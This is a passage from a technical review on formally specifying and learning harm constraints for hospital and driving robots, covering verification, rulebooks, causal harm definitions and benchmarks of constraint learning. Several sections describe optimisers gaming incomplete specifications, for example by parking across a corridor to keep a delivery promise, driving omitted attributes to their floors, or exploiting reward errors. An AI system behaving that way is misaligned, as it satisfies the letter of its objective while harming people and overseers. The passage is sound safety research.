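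Keeping the robustness above zero and making it as large as possible are different goals, and Tumova and colleagues treat them as separate problems. If the robot only has to keep robustness above zero, it can get on with its delivery once it is 0.5 metres from everybody. If it has to maximise robustness, every extra centimetre improves its score, and the best plan may be to avoid the ward altogether. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because the pressure to optimise ends once it has done so.

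### Proof before deployment

The distances in a proof come from a world model because the next 10 seconds can't be measured in advance. A verifier takes a model of the robot, a model of its surroundings and the formula, and checks the formula against every path that the two models allow.

Tumova and colleagues explain how this works when the model has a finite number of states. An algorithm first translates a linear temporal logic formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of events and tracks which obligations remain open. For the doorway rule without its time limit, the automaton needs only two states, "no call outstanding" and "call outstanding". The algorithm then combines the automaton with a map of the robot's possible moves and searches the combined graph for a route into a loop that the robot can repeat forever while meeting every obligation. If it finds one,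 the robot has a plan that is correct by design. If there is none, no plan in that model can satisfy the formula. Engineers verify an existing controller with a similar search for a path that breaks the rule.

The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, although it is usually much smaller in practice. Verification is even harder for signal temporal logic because the problem is generally undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case.

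The half-metre rule would fail such a check because a patient can walk up to a robot parked with its back to a wall, where it cannot move away. The engineers can fix this by also allowing the robot to stand still, as in the earlier version of the rule. They also need to assume limits on what the surroundings can do, which they can write as "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantee holds". For example, if nobody walks faster than 1.5 metres per second, the brakes slow the robot by at least 1 metre per second squared, and the robot can see everyone near it, then it is always more than half a metre from people or standing still.

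### Barrier functions, reachability and shields

The failure set for this rule contains the states in which the robot is moving within half a metre of somebody. To stay out of it, the robot needs room for its own stopping distance, v²/(2b) at speed v and braking rate b, and for people who walk towards it. Stopping takes v/b seconds, in which a person at the fastest walking speed, w, covers w × v/b metres. The robot can therefore still stop in time if

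h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b) − w × v/b ≥ 0

At 1.5 metres per second, it must start to brake at least 3.875 metres from the nearest person. If everyone stood still, 1.625 metres would be enough.

The function h is a barrier function. While the robot is moving, h is negative in the unsafe set and zero on its edge. To keep the robot out of that set, the controller has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive setting. The condition lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. With α = 1 and the numbers above, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second may keep its speed when the nearest person is 6.875 metres away. At 5.375 metres it must brake at half strength or more, and at 3.875 metres it must brake fully. A larger α would let it brake later and harder.

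Few robots move simply enough for engineers to write h by hand. Reachability analysis instead computes the unsafe set by working backwards from the failure set. It marks a state unsafe if, whatever the robot does, the worst behaviour the model allows could push it into a state already marked unsafe. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of quantities needed to describe a state. Eight quantities could describe the position and motion of one robot and one person, and a grid with 50 values for each quantity has about 39 trillion cells. Tumova and colleagues point out that, for continuous motion, the method requires at least an approximate solution to a high-dimensional partial differential equation.

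A shield applies the result while the robot is running. Suppose a neural network plans the robot's movements and proposes to speed up when a nurse is 5.375 metres ahead. The shield calculates that the robot must brake at half strength and sends that command to the wheels instead. If the proposal is within the limit, the shield lets it through. Engineers then have to prove only that the shield is correct, not the network, which is attractive because large learned models increasingly control robots. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses signal temporal logic to state the operating constraints of such a robot. However, a shield can approve the wrong action if its distance sensor is faulty or the robot's brakes are worn.

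Some formulas can't be checked in time to intervene. After a dose of medication, the monitor designed by Franchini and colleagues can't determine for certain whether the patient's blood pressure fell as expected until the response window closes. By then the dose has already had its effect, though the monitor can still alert a clinician or lock the pill dispenser.

### Rules that conflict

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. Suppose the robot is in the doorway of a resuscitation room when a gurney arrives, and the only way out takes it within 0.4 metres of a nurse. A specification that requires the robot to obey all the rules then has no solution and gives no guidance.

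Rulebooks deal with this by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method, which they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and moves down the list only to break ties. A rulebook for the doorway might look like this:

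| Rule, most important first | Robot stays | Robot leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy transferred to people | 0 | 0 |
| Seconds spent blocking an emergency | 20 | 2 |
| Seconds spent moving within 0.5 metres of a person | 0 | 2 |
| Seconds of delay to the delivery | 0 | 15 |

The two options tie on the first rule, and leaving is better on the second, so the robot leaves.

A score that measures how badly a rule is broken can still guide the car after a violation. Censi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit of 45 km/h. If the rule scores 1 whenever the car exceeds the limit, slowing down does not improve the score once the car has broken it. If the score is the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess, slowing down keeps the score lower. They also give the example of scoring a collision by its kinetic energy, so that a car that can no longer avoid hitting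 somebody will still brake as hard as it can.

Unlike penalties subtracted from a reward, ranked rules can't be traded off against each other. In this rulebook, saving time never justifies blocking an emergency for even one more second. This strictness can also give odd results, since the robot would accept any amount of time spent squeezing past staff to clear the doorway one second sooner.

The ranking can also contain contentious choices. In one of the paper's examples, a car can either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. If the rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, the car hits the object. Censi and colleagues would ideally leave such priorities to national regulation based on public debate. A rulebook may leave two rules unranked relative to each other, such as staying in lane and keeping clear of an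 obstacle, but in the paper's process developers have to settle the order before the planner can use the rulebook.

Repairs are harder near the top of the list. A rule added at the bottom never reverses an existing preference between outcomes, but one added higher up can. If the engineers find they left out a serious harm, they will want to rank it highly, and they then have to recheck the decisions that were correct under the old rulebook.

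### Defining harm itself

Distance, blocking time and kinetic energy are proxies for harm. A more ambitious approach is to define harm itself formally, so that designers could use one definition in many specifications. Under the simplest candidate, a counterfactual definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a well-known objection to the counterfactual definition of harm. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so by this definition the heart attack did not harm him.

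Their own definition uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others. The model includes an outcome, a utility between 0 and 1 that measures how good the outcome is for the person, and a default utility that represents what the person could reasonably expect. An event harms the person if two conditions hold:

- The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
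- There is an alternative to the event such that the event, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Whether an event counts as harm depends largely on how "caused" is defined. The test for a cause replaces the event with the alternative and may hold other variables at their actual values. In Batman's case, the cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. If that fact is held fixed and the heart attack is removed, he survives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, the heart attack also harmed him.

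The same reasoning would apply if the hospital robot delayed a resuscitation team at one door and a locked door further on would otherwise have delayed them just as long. The robot did no harm under the counterfactual definition, but it did under the causal one, provided that the patient could expect the team to arrive on time.

In one disputed case, an autonomous car finds a stationary car in its path. It will hit that car within 8 seconds, but the system allows its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The autonomous car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the collision would have. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the definition counts this as harm. Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which further requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. The manufacturer considers only two options, the fence or doing nothing, so by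 its account there was no strict harm. Bob claims that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that third option and he could have swerved safely, the car strictly harmed him.

The definition shows exactly where the two sides disagree, but it cannot settle this dispute and isn't meant to. The default has a similar role. Not tipping a waiter counts as harm only where waiters can expect tips. So before a machine can apply the definition in a specification, someone has to decide which options and expectations belong in the model. The computation is also intractable in general, although Beckers and colleagues expect the models in practice to be small enough to check every possibility.

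Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action as the baseline instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who takes the default action by following the guidelines could then never harm a patient, even one who has a rare and severe allergic reaction. Each side also argues that the other gives the modeller too much freedom. Beckers and colleagues object that the general definition in *Counterfactual harm* lets the modeller choose the causal paths, while Richens and colleagues object that the modeller can pick any contingency that produces harm under the other definition.

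Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, identify a further problem with ranking options by how often they leave someone worse off. In their hypothetical example, strong antibiotics for tuberculosis are at least as likely to help a patient as to harm one when compared with no treatment, and so are weak antibiotics when compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. A system that always switched to the less harmful option could therefore keep cycling among the three. Ranking treatments by average utility avoids this problem, but requires someone to assign a number to each outcome, including death.

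Formal definitions of harm are easier to enforce in narrow settings. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that helps experts classify cases. Harm can occur only when experts would have been right on their own, and the method keeps average harm below a limit the user sets. Even in this setting, harm can be estimated or bounded from recorded data only under certain assumptions.

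### Conservative specifications

When designers cannot specify exactly which actions are harmful, they can deliberately write a specification that is stricter than necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such conservative specifications as sufficient but not necessary for safety. A system that satisfies one is safe, but many of the actions it forbids would also be harmless.

The stopping rule above is conservative because it assumes anyone might turn and walk straight at the robot at 1.5 metres per second. The robot has to slow to about 0.3 metres per second to pass a patient 1 metre away, but it could travel at 1 metre per second if the engineers could assume that patients stand still. A 30-metre corridor lined with patients therefore takes about 100 seconds instead of 30, even though almost none of them would have moved.

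Dalrymple and colleagues mention, as one of the more extreme proposals, a requirement that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn about it. This rule would cover many harms that nobody had thought to list, but it would also exclude most useful work. For example, a robot can't make deliveries without influencing the world.

A cautious world model also has drawbacks. Engineers often model more behaviour than can really occur, so that a proof will cover everything that does. Seshia and colleagues warn that for a car in rush-hour traffic this is likely to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. An algorithm that searches for a safe plan may also find none. Engineers can then weaken the rule, look for the plan that violates it least or add assumptions, but all of these give up some protection. They can instead improve the robot without giving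 up protection. With brakes twice as strong, it could pass the patients at about 0.56 metres per second under the same rule.

### What a proof covers

If the verifier returns yes, the formula holds on every path in the world model, as long as the assumptions are true. This guarantee is an if–then statement, which is also true whenever its "if" part is false. So if a porter runs round a corner at 3 metres per second and the robot hits him, the proof is still correct, because it covered only people who move at up to 1.5 metres per second.

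Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend choosing assumptions that the system can check while it is running. The robot could measure how fast people are walking and how well its brakes respond, but it would struggle to check that nobody is standing behind a closed door.

Even rare errors in the model weaken the guarantee over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved to satisfy the specification in the model for n steps will satisfy it in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the robot takes ten steps per second and the probability of a model error is at most 1 in 10,000 at each step. The guaranteed probability is then 99% over the 10 seconds of the original formula, but 55% over a ten-minute delivery. The robot may do much better than that, since many errors will be harmless,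 but the proof does not establish this.

The physical system can also differ from its description. In the formula, d is the true distance, but the robot acts on its sensors' estimate of it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

A proof also does not show that the engineers wrote the right formula, and careful reading may not reveal a mistake. In an experiment reported in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), people judged correctly whether such specifications would do their job only 45% of the time on average. A harm the engineers left out, such as the blocked door of the resuscitation room, is even harder to find because nothing in the formula refers to it.

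## What mathematical results show about incomplete statements of harm

Mathematicians can work out some of what happens when a system acts on an incomplete statement of harm, even if nobody knows what is missing. They can do this whether people wrote the statement or an algorithm learned it. Their theorems hold for every system that meets the assumptions, and tests on a few robots can never establish something that general. Some of the assumptions are strong, and what each theorem implies for graceful failure depends largely on them.

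### What safe demonstrations reveal

Qadri and colleagues first compare two experts with the same reward. One avoids only the failure set, such as contact with a patient. The other avoids the whole unsafe set, which also includes every state from which failure is certain. Both experts have the same best policies, because the first can avoid failure only by staying out of the whole unsafe set too. Even unlimited demonstrations therefore cannot show which of the two sets an expert was trying to avoid.

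The proof treats failure from the unsafe set as certain. If the model includes disturbances, such as slippery patches of floor, failure is certain only in the worst case. Under milder disturbances, a driver could go slightly into the unsafe set without failing, and the recording would then show part of that set as safe.

A second proof establishes which of the two sets an idealised learner recovers. The learner first trains an unconstrained policy with entropy regularisation, so that it visits every state. A classifier then compares how often this policy and the expert visit each state s. The best cost function it can find is

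c(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s))

where ρ_L and ρ_E are the shares of time that the learner and the expert spend in s. The expert never enters the unsafe set, so ρ_E is zero there and the cost is infinite. In every state the expert does visit, the cost is finite. The forbidden region is therefore exactly the unsafe set, provided that the optimiser is perfect and the expert visits every safe state. One task rarely gives such coverage, but the result also holds if many tasks cover the safe states between them.

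The same paper tests the prediction on a simulated car that has to get around a circular obstacle. An agile version of the car had about twice as much control over its speed and turning as a less agile one. For each version, the learner received about 200 safe demonstrations from policies that knew where the obstacle was, and a standard solver separately computed the true unsafe set on a grid of 8 million cells. The learned constraint resembled the computed set in both cases, staying close to the obstacle for the agile car and reaching further out for the less agile one. The paper attributes the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations covered poorly. Because the demonstrators were trained policies and the state had only three dimensions, the experiment is good evidence for the theorem in conditions close to its assumptions, but weaker evidence about nurses steering a robot.

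A learned boundary thus depends on the demonstrator's brakes. Suppose the staff use a robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, so the learner finds that it is unsafe to be less than 1 metre from an obstacle at that speed. The hospital then applies this boundary to two new robots.

| Robot | Braking rate (m/s²) | Stopping distance at 2 m/s | Learned boundary of 1 metre |
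|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the demonstrations | 2 | 1 metre | Correct |
| Weaker brakes | 1 | 2 metres | 1 metre too permissive |
| Stronger brakes | 4 | 0.5 metres | 0.5 metres too strict |

The permissive error is dangerous if the controller checks the boundary one moment at a time, as a safety critic with a threshold does. Such a controller lets the robot with weaker brakes reach the 1-metre mark at full speed. Even if the robot then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. A controller that plans the whole trip with the correct braking rate avoids this, because it correctly calculates that the robot must start to brake at 2 metres to stay out of the forbidden region. Qadri and colleagues analyse planners of this second kind and conclude that a transferred constraint either works about as well as a native one or makes the robot too cautious. Sometimes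 it leaves no permitted plan. Whether the constraint is too permissive or too cautious therefore depends on both how engineers learned it and how they enforce it.

A written rule against contact transfers to all three robots, because contact means the same thing for each of them. Engineers put each new robot's braking rate into the formula for stopping distance and get 2 metres for one and 0.5 metres for the other. If they do not know the new rate, their boundary will be wrong too. They also lose the advantage if they write "stay 1 metre away at 2 metres per second", because that rule assumes the first robot's braking rate, as the learned cost does.

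To get closer to the failure set, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one constraint from each of several robots and keeping only the region that all of them forbid. With the three robots in the table, the boundary at 2 metres per second would shrink to 0.5 metres, and with ever stronger brakes it would approach the point of contact. When the robot stays the same, however, having its dynamics built into the constraint is useful, because the learner obtains the unsafe set without a compute-intensive reachability analysis.

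### Several explanations for the same behaviour

The failure set and the unsafe set are a special case of non-identifiability. A quantity is non-identifiable if different values of it predict exactly the same data, so collecting more data does not help determine which value is correct.

Suppose staff can drive to a ward either through the resuscitation area or around it, and they go through it on exactly 1% of trips. If experts favour higher rewards but do not always take the best route, the probability of going through with no constraint is

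P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

where Δ is the extra reward of the route through the area. One explanation is that the staff simply find this route unattractive. A Δ of −4.6 gives 1% with no constraint at all. Another is that they would happily use it most of the time but observe a limit of one trip in a hundred. Under that limit, every Δ above −4.6 also gives exactly 1%. A million more trips would measure the 1% more precisely without favouring either explanation.

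The two explanations predict different behavior when the task changes. Suppose an urgent delivery raises the reward for the route through the area by 5. The staff would take it on 60% of trips if they merely disliked the route, but still on only 1% if they were observing a limit. A robot that learned the wrong explanation would start driving through resuscitations, and no one could have foreseen this from its training data.

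*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this. Without constraints, demonstrations from this kind of expert determine the reward up to potential shaping, a type of bonus for moving between states that cannot change which policy is best. When the expert is at the limit of a constraint, the demonstrations also fit any reward that gives a stronger incentive to exceed that limit. Under the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the constraint's multiplier increases to offset the stronger incentive, so the behaviour stays the same.

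*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) assumes the reward is known to avoid this ambiguity, and its method can learn only one constraint. The paper also says that if the demonstrations are imperfect, the method would likely find other constraints under which they are optimal. For example, if a porter takes needlessly wide turns, the method may learn to treat the inside of each corner as dangerous.

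Even when the reward is known, several constraints may fit the data equally well. For example, the data can't show whether crossing the wet shower floor is forbidden if nobody had any reason to cross it. The designers then have to choose between the constraints. Choosing the smallest one that explains the data tends to lead to errors that permit harm, while choosing the largest tends to lead to errors of caution. Engineers who write a specification also have to choose and may choose wrongly, but their colleagues can read the choice and argue with it.

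### Harms left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens when an objective omits things that people value. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot's objective includes only J of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

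The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two attributes at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to a peak of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero, which brings the total down to 14.1, lower than at the start. Anyone who stopped testing near the peak would conclude that the objective worked well.

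The paper's first theorem shows that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, and score higher.

The second theorem shows that, for any level of utility, optimisation eventually takes the person below it if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this by considering all possible states with at least that much utility. One of them scores highest on the robot's objective, but the robot can beat that score by taking still more from the omitted attribute. The states it ends up in must therefore have utility below the chosen level.

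This guarantee of harm holds exactly when, for each level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute ensure this under some further technical conditions. The lowest value the omitted attributes can take matters just as much. In the recommendation example, they could go no lower than zero, and the loss was about a fifth of the starting utility. The minimum is much lower when the omitted attribute is whether a patient survives.

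The theorem is about objectives, but much of it carries over to constraints. A constraint that keeps an attribute at or above a certain level raises that attribute's floor. The first proof still applies, so the robot brings each protected attribute down to its new floor and each unmentioned one down to its old floor. If interruptions save time, a hospital robot that may interrupt one treatment in a hundred will use its whole allowance. If nobody mentioned blocked doors, the limit on interruptions does not prevent them. It may make them more common if waiting in doorways becomes the fastest remaining way to work.

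This holds whether people wrote the constraint or an algorithm learned it, but it does depend on the reward, which creates the incentive to cause harms the constraint omits. A robot that gains no reward by blocking doors will block them only by accident, and the theorem does not predict how often that happens.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies, one of which requires the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was. Under this requirement, an objective that values the mentioned attributes correctly produces real gains. This amounts to a very conservative specification, and it is hard to apply because somebody has to detect changes in attributes that nobody has listed.

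Another remedy is to let people revise the objective while the robot is working. The objective should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resources. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Sensitivity starts at 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the designers were right to choose revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and people have to switch the system off or change its objective.

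This second remedy works only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react. If the robot might destroy an omitted attribute for almost no gain, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss. When both conditions hold, an incomplete statement of harm can still lead to good results if people notice the problem and repair the statement quickly enough.

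### Small training errors and large harms

A learned cost can also fail when the harm does appear in its training data. Engineers usually judge such a function by its average error, which gives each state a weight that depends on how often it occurs in the data. An optimised policy may spend its time elsewhere. Let e(s) be the size of the error in state s, μ(s) the share of the data that comes from s, and ν(s) the share of time the new policy spends there. Then

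Σ ν(s) e(s) ≤ max(ν(s)/μ(s)) × Σ μ(s) e(s)

The sum on the right is the training error, and the sum on the left is the average error in use. The maximum is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the data. If the policy visits a state that is missing from the data, this ratio is infinite, and a low training error does not guarantee a low average error in use.

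Suppose one recorded step in 1,000 took place on the wet shower floor, where the true cost is 1. A learned function that assigns this floor a cost of 0 and is right everywhere else has an average training error of 0.001. If the robot then finds a shortcut through the showers and spends a fifth of its time there, the true cost is 0.2 per step, which is 200 times the training error, while the learned cost remains at zero.

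A strong planner makes this kind of failure much more likely. Suppose 1,000 plans are harmful, all of them are faster than any harmless plan, and the learned cost wrongly approves 10. A weak planner considers one harmful plan at random and takes a harmless route if the learned cost rejects it, so it does harm 1% of the time. A planner that examines every plan and picks the fastest permitted one does harm every time. The result is the same for a written rule that wrongly permits 10 of the harmful plans.

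*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a related theorem about learned rewards, in which a small error in an otherwise exact reward leads to severe misalignment. In its example, an agent can stay in an instrumental state, which is useful for reaching the goal, or move on to the goal and earn a large reward M. After reaching the goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The learned reward wrongly gives M/20 for each step in the instrumental state. If M is 100 and the agent can reach the goal once every 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step, while waiting in the instrumental state earns 5, so the agent never pursues the goal.

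A delivery robot with such a reward might wait forever at the pharmacy counter because every good delivery passes through it. This failure would be fairly mild, since the staff would soon notice. The theorem does not directly cover safety costs, but when negative costs can offset positive ones, as in Safe RLHF, a system could accumulate negative costs by staying in a state that the cost function wrongly rates as very safe.

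Designers can restore a guarantee by keeping the new policy close to the behaviour in the data, which limits the ratio ν/μ. Optimisation then improves the robot's behaviour less than intended.

Formal verification can have the same problem. The bound of (1 − ε)^n on the probability of satisfying a specification holds only if the world model is accurate at every step the policy takes. If engineers learned the model from data and measured only its average error, an optimised policy can lead the robot into states where the model is wrong.

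### A formal definition of graceful failure

Researchers in formal methods have defined graceful failure mathematically for one kind of error, in which the engineers' assumptions about the world turn out to be false. They work mainly on synthesis, in which an algorithm generates a controller directly from a specification. If the specification only requires the controller to behave correctly when every assumption holds, the controller can do anything after a single violation and still satisfy it.

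*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a flight control system designed for at most 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a controller that stops serving all planes still satisfies its specification. Ignoring the extra plane or responding a little more slowly would be much better, but a synthesis algorithm may produce the useless controller, for instance because that controller needs a smaller circuit.

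A controller can also satisfy its specification by making one of the specification's assumptions false. The same paper compares this with a coach who promises to win a match as long as no player is injured, and then injures one. A hospital robot required to deliver on time "provided that no corridor is blocked" could meet this requirement by parking across a corridor.

Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, aim for systems that degrade gracefully, meaning that a few environment failures should cause only a few system failures. They measure this by the ratio of system errors to environment errors and find the best controller by solving a game in which the system tries to keep the ratio low. Roughly, a system with a ratio of k is k-robust, as *A theory of robust software synthesis* (2011) explains.

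Suppose the hospital robot's controller takes ten steps per second, k is 2, and the engineers assume that nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres per second. If a porter runs for one second, the assumption fails for ten steps. The robot may then break its distance rule for at most 20 steps, or two seconds. Under the ordinary specification, it would have no obligations from then on.

To use a ratio, engineers have to decide what counts as one error. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, avoid this by replacing true and false with five values. For the formula "p always holds", the values are:

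| Value | What happens over time |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p always holds |
| 0111 | p fails only finitely many times |
| 0011 | p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at least once but only finitely many times |
| 0000 | p never holds |

An implication is fully true when the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's. For example, if people break the speed assumption only finitely many times, the robot may break its distance rule only finitely many times. If the guarantee's value is lower than the assumption's, the implication takes the guarantee's value, so engineers still know which weaker guarantee they have. Engineers can apply the logic to existing formulas without adding numbers. Verification takes time exponential in the size of the formula, as in ordinary linear temporal logic, but with a larger base.

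"Finitely many" can still be a very large number. Three near misses and three million near misses get the same value, and so does a single fatal collision. A ratio is more informative, but it counts errors, not injuries, unless engineers build severity into the count. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues also object that existing robust synthesis methods optimise only for the environment's worst behaviour, so the resulting controller may do less than it could when people are cooperative. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023) extends the five-valued approach to systems with random behaviour, because the original logic considers only one run at a time.

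All of these definitions compare violations of a stated assumption with violations of a stated guarantee. A robot that blocks the resuscitation room violates neither if the engineers wrote no assumption or guarantee that covers it. Robust synthesis therefore deals with mistakes in the world model but not with omitted harms. Engineers cannot apply it directly to a learned cost, because the cost's assumptions about its surroundings are implicit in the training data. They would first have to write down the conditions under which they expect the cost to be accurate.

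### Satisfying a specification or maximising a score

The results on omitted attributes partly support the argument that a system gains nothing by optimizing further once it has fully satisfied its specification, whereas it can always lower an unbounded cost a little more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot raises its objective as high as it can. If the robot only has to find a plan that meets a fixed standard, that assumption is false, and their proof that utility must fall no longer applies.

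But the relief from open-ended pressure comes from having a fixed standard, which a learned cost can also have. In the constrained decision problem, a policy gains nothing by reducing its expected cost further below the limit d. Written specifications can create open-ended pressure too, if a robot has to maximise the robustness of its distance rule or the probability of satisfying it. Such a robot might even lock a ward door to keep people away.

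A fixed safety standard also does not limit the task reward. If the robot has to meet the specification and then deliver as fast as possible, it will look for the fastest permitted plan, even if that plan causes harms the specification omits. To remove the incentive to look for faster plans, designers have to set a fixed standard for the task as well, such as "deliver within ten minutes". The robot could then accept the first plan that meets both standards.

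Even with limits, the system must still choose among acceptable plans. A search that prefers short programs, small circuits or low energy use is still optimising, which can produce a useless result, as the flight controller shows. Choosing at random avoids a systematic push towards omitted harms, but a random plan can still cause one. The argument therefore supports using limits instead of open-ended scores, but it gives only weak support for preferring written rules to learned costs.

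### Which approach each result favours

Most of these results favour written specifications for harms that people can state. For omitted harms, the better method is the one that covers more of them or allows faster repairs, and no theorem here determines which one does.

| Result | Approach it favours | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations reveal the unsafe set, not the failure set | Written rules if the robot changes, learned costs if it stays the same | Engineers do not know the new dynamics, or the written rule has the old ones built in |
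| Several constraints explain the same behaviour | Written rules | Nobody can state the right constraint, or varied tasks rule out the alternatives |
| Optimisation drives omitted attributes to their floors | Neither | One method covers more harms or is quicker to repair |
| A small training error allows large harm | Written rules | The rule has gaps of its own, or the verifier relies on a learned world model |
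| Robust synthesis limits the effect of broken assumptions | Written rules | The harm is missing from the guarantee |
| A fixed standard relieves optimisation pressure | Neither | Designers attach an open-ended score to one and a limit to the other |

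## Experiments in simulation and on robots

Theorems show what can go wrong when a statement of harm is incomplete, but not how often or how badly. To measure this, researchers usually choose a constraint, hide it from the learning algorithm, supply demonstrations that obey it, and count how often the resulting policy breaks it. They run most of these tests in simulators, where collisions cause no injuries.

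### An early benchmark

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first common set of tests for inverse constraint learning. In four of them, a simulated robot earns reward for covering distance but must not cross an invisible line. In a fifth, a pendulum earns more reward on one side but must not go too far in that direction. The last two use a car on a simulated motorway. In one test it must stay below 40 metres per second, and in the other it must keep at least 20 metres from other cars.

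The motorway traffic comes from recordings of real drivers. Nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers obey, so the researchers created the demonstrations by training agents with access to the true constraint and keeping the runs that satisfied it. They then tested four algorithms. BC2L trains a classifier to tell expert behaviour from the learner's, MECL estimates the most likely constraint, GACL subtracts a penalty from the reward, and VICRL, their own method, learns a probability distribution over possible constraints. The table gives the percentage of test runs that broke the true constraint.

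| Test | BC2L | MECL | GACL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 47 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 58 | 73 | 100 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 19 | 0 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 84 | 88 | 42 | 59 |
| Motorway, speed | 33 | 31 | 14 | 24 |
| Motorway, distance | 33 | 41 | 19 | 31 |

No algorithm was best in every environment. GACL broke the motorway constraints least often, but it drove badly, with average rewards of −19.3 and −17.0, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for VICRL. On the swimmer, every algorithm broke the constraint in at least 42% of runs, although the true rule is a limit on one coordinate that an engineer could write in a few characters.

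Liu and colleagues also made the half-cheetah's experts act randomly at times, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the constraint. The learned policies then broke it significantly more often, because the algorithms treat what the experts did as permitted. With moderate random noise in the robot's movements, BC2L and MECL instead learned stricter constraints and broke the true one less often.

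### Learning without unsafe data

Many later methods still need recordings of behaviour that may break the constraint. CF-KKT, the hybrid method by Zhang and colleagues, learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone and generates hypothetical unsafe alternatives.

The simplest experiments assume that the form of the rule is known and only one number is missing. Two robots, the half-cheetah and the ant, had to stay at or above a position of −3. From a single demonstration for each robot, a solver based on optimality conditions estimated −2.98 for the half-cheetah, which is almost exact, and −2.05 for the ant, which is too strict. The main baseline, ICSDICE, estimated −1.23 for the half-cheetah, which is much too strict, and −3.99 for the ant, which is too permissive.

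The next experiments used four flat mazes with forbidden regions of unknown shape. CF-KKT received about 30,000 steps of safe demonstrations per maze, and the baselines received another 7,000 steps that could include violations. A planner then used each learned map to find a route to the goal. For comparison, the researchers gave the same planner the true map. The table shows the share of time spent in the forbidden region, with the reward in brackets (closer to zero is better).

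| Maze | True map | CF-KKT | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% (−58.2) | 4.2% (−55.6) | 17.4% (−45.8) |
| Wide | 3.2% (−70.2) | 8.5% (−68.5) | 20.0% (−63.4) |
| Disk | 0.0% (−48.5) | 8.0% (−48.3) | 14.0% (−47.1) |
| Zigzag | 6.0% (−68.3) | 9.3% (−62.4) | 20.9% (−56.4) |

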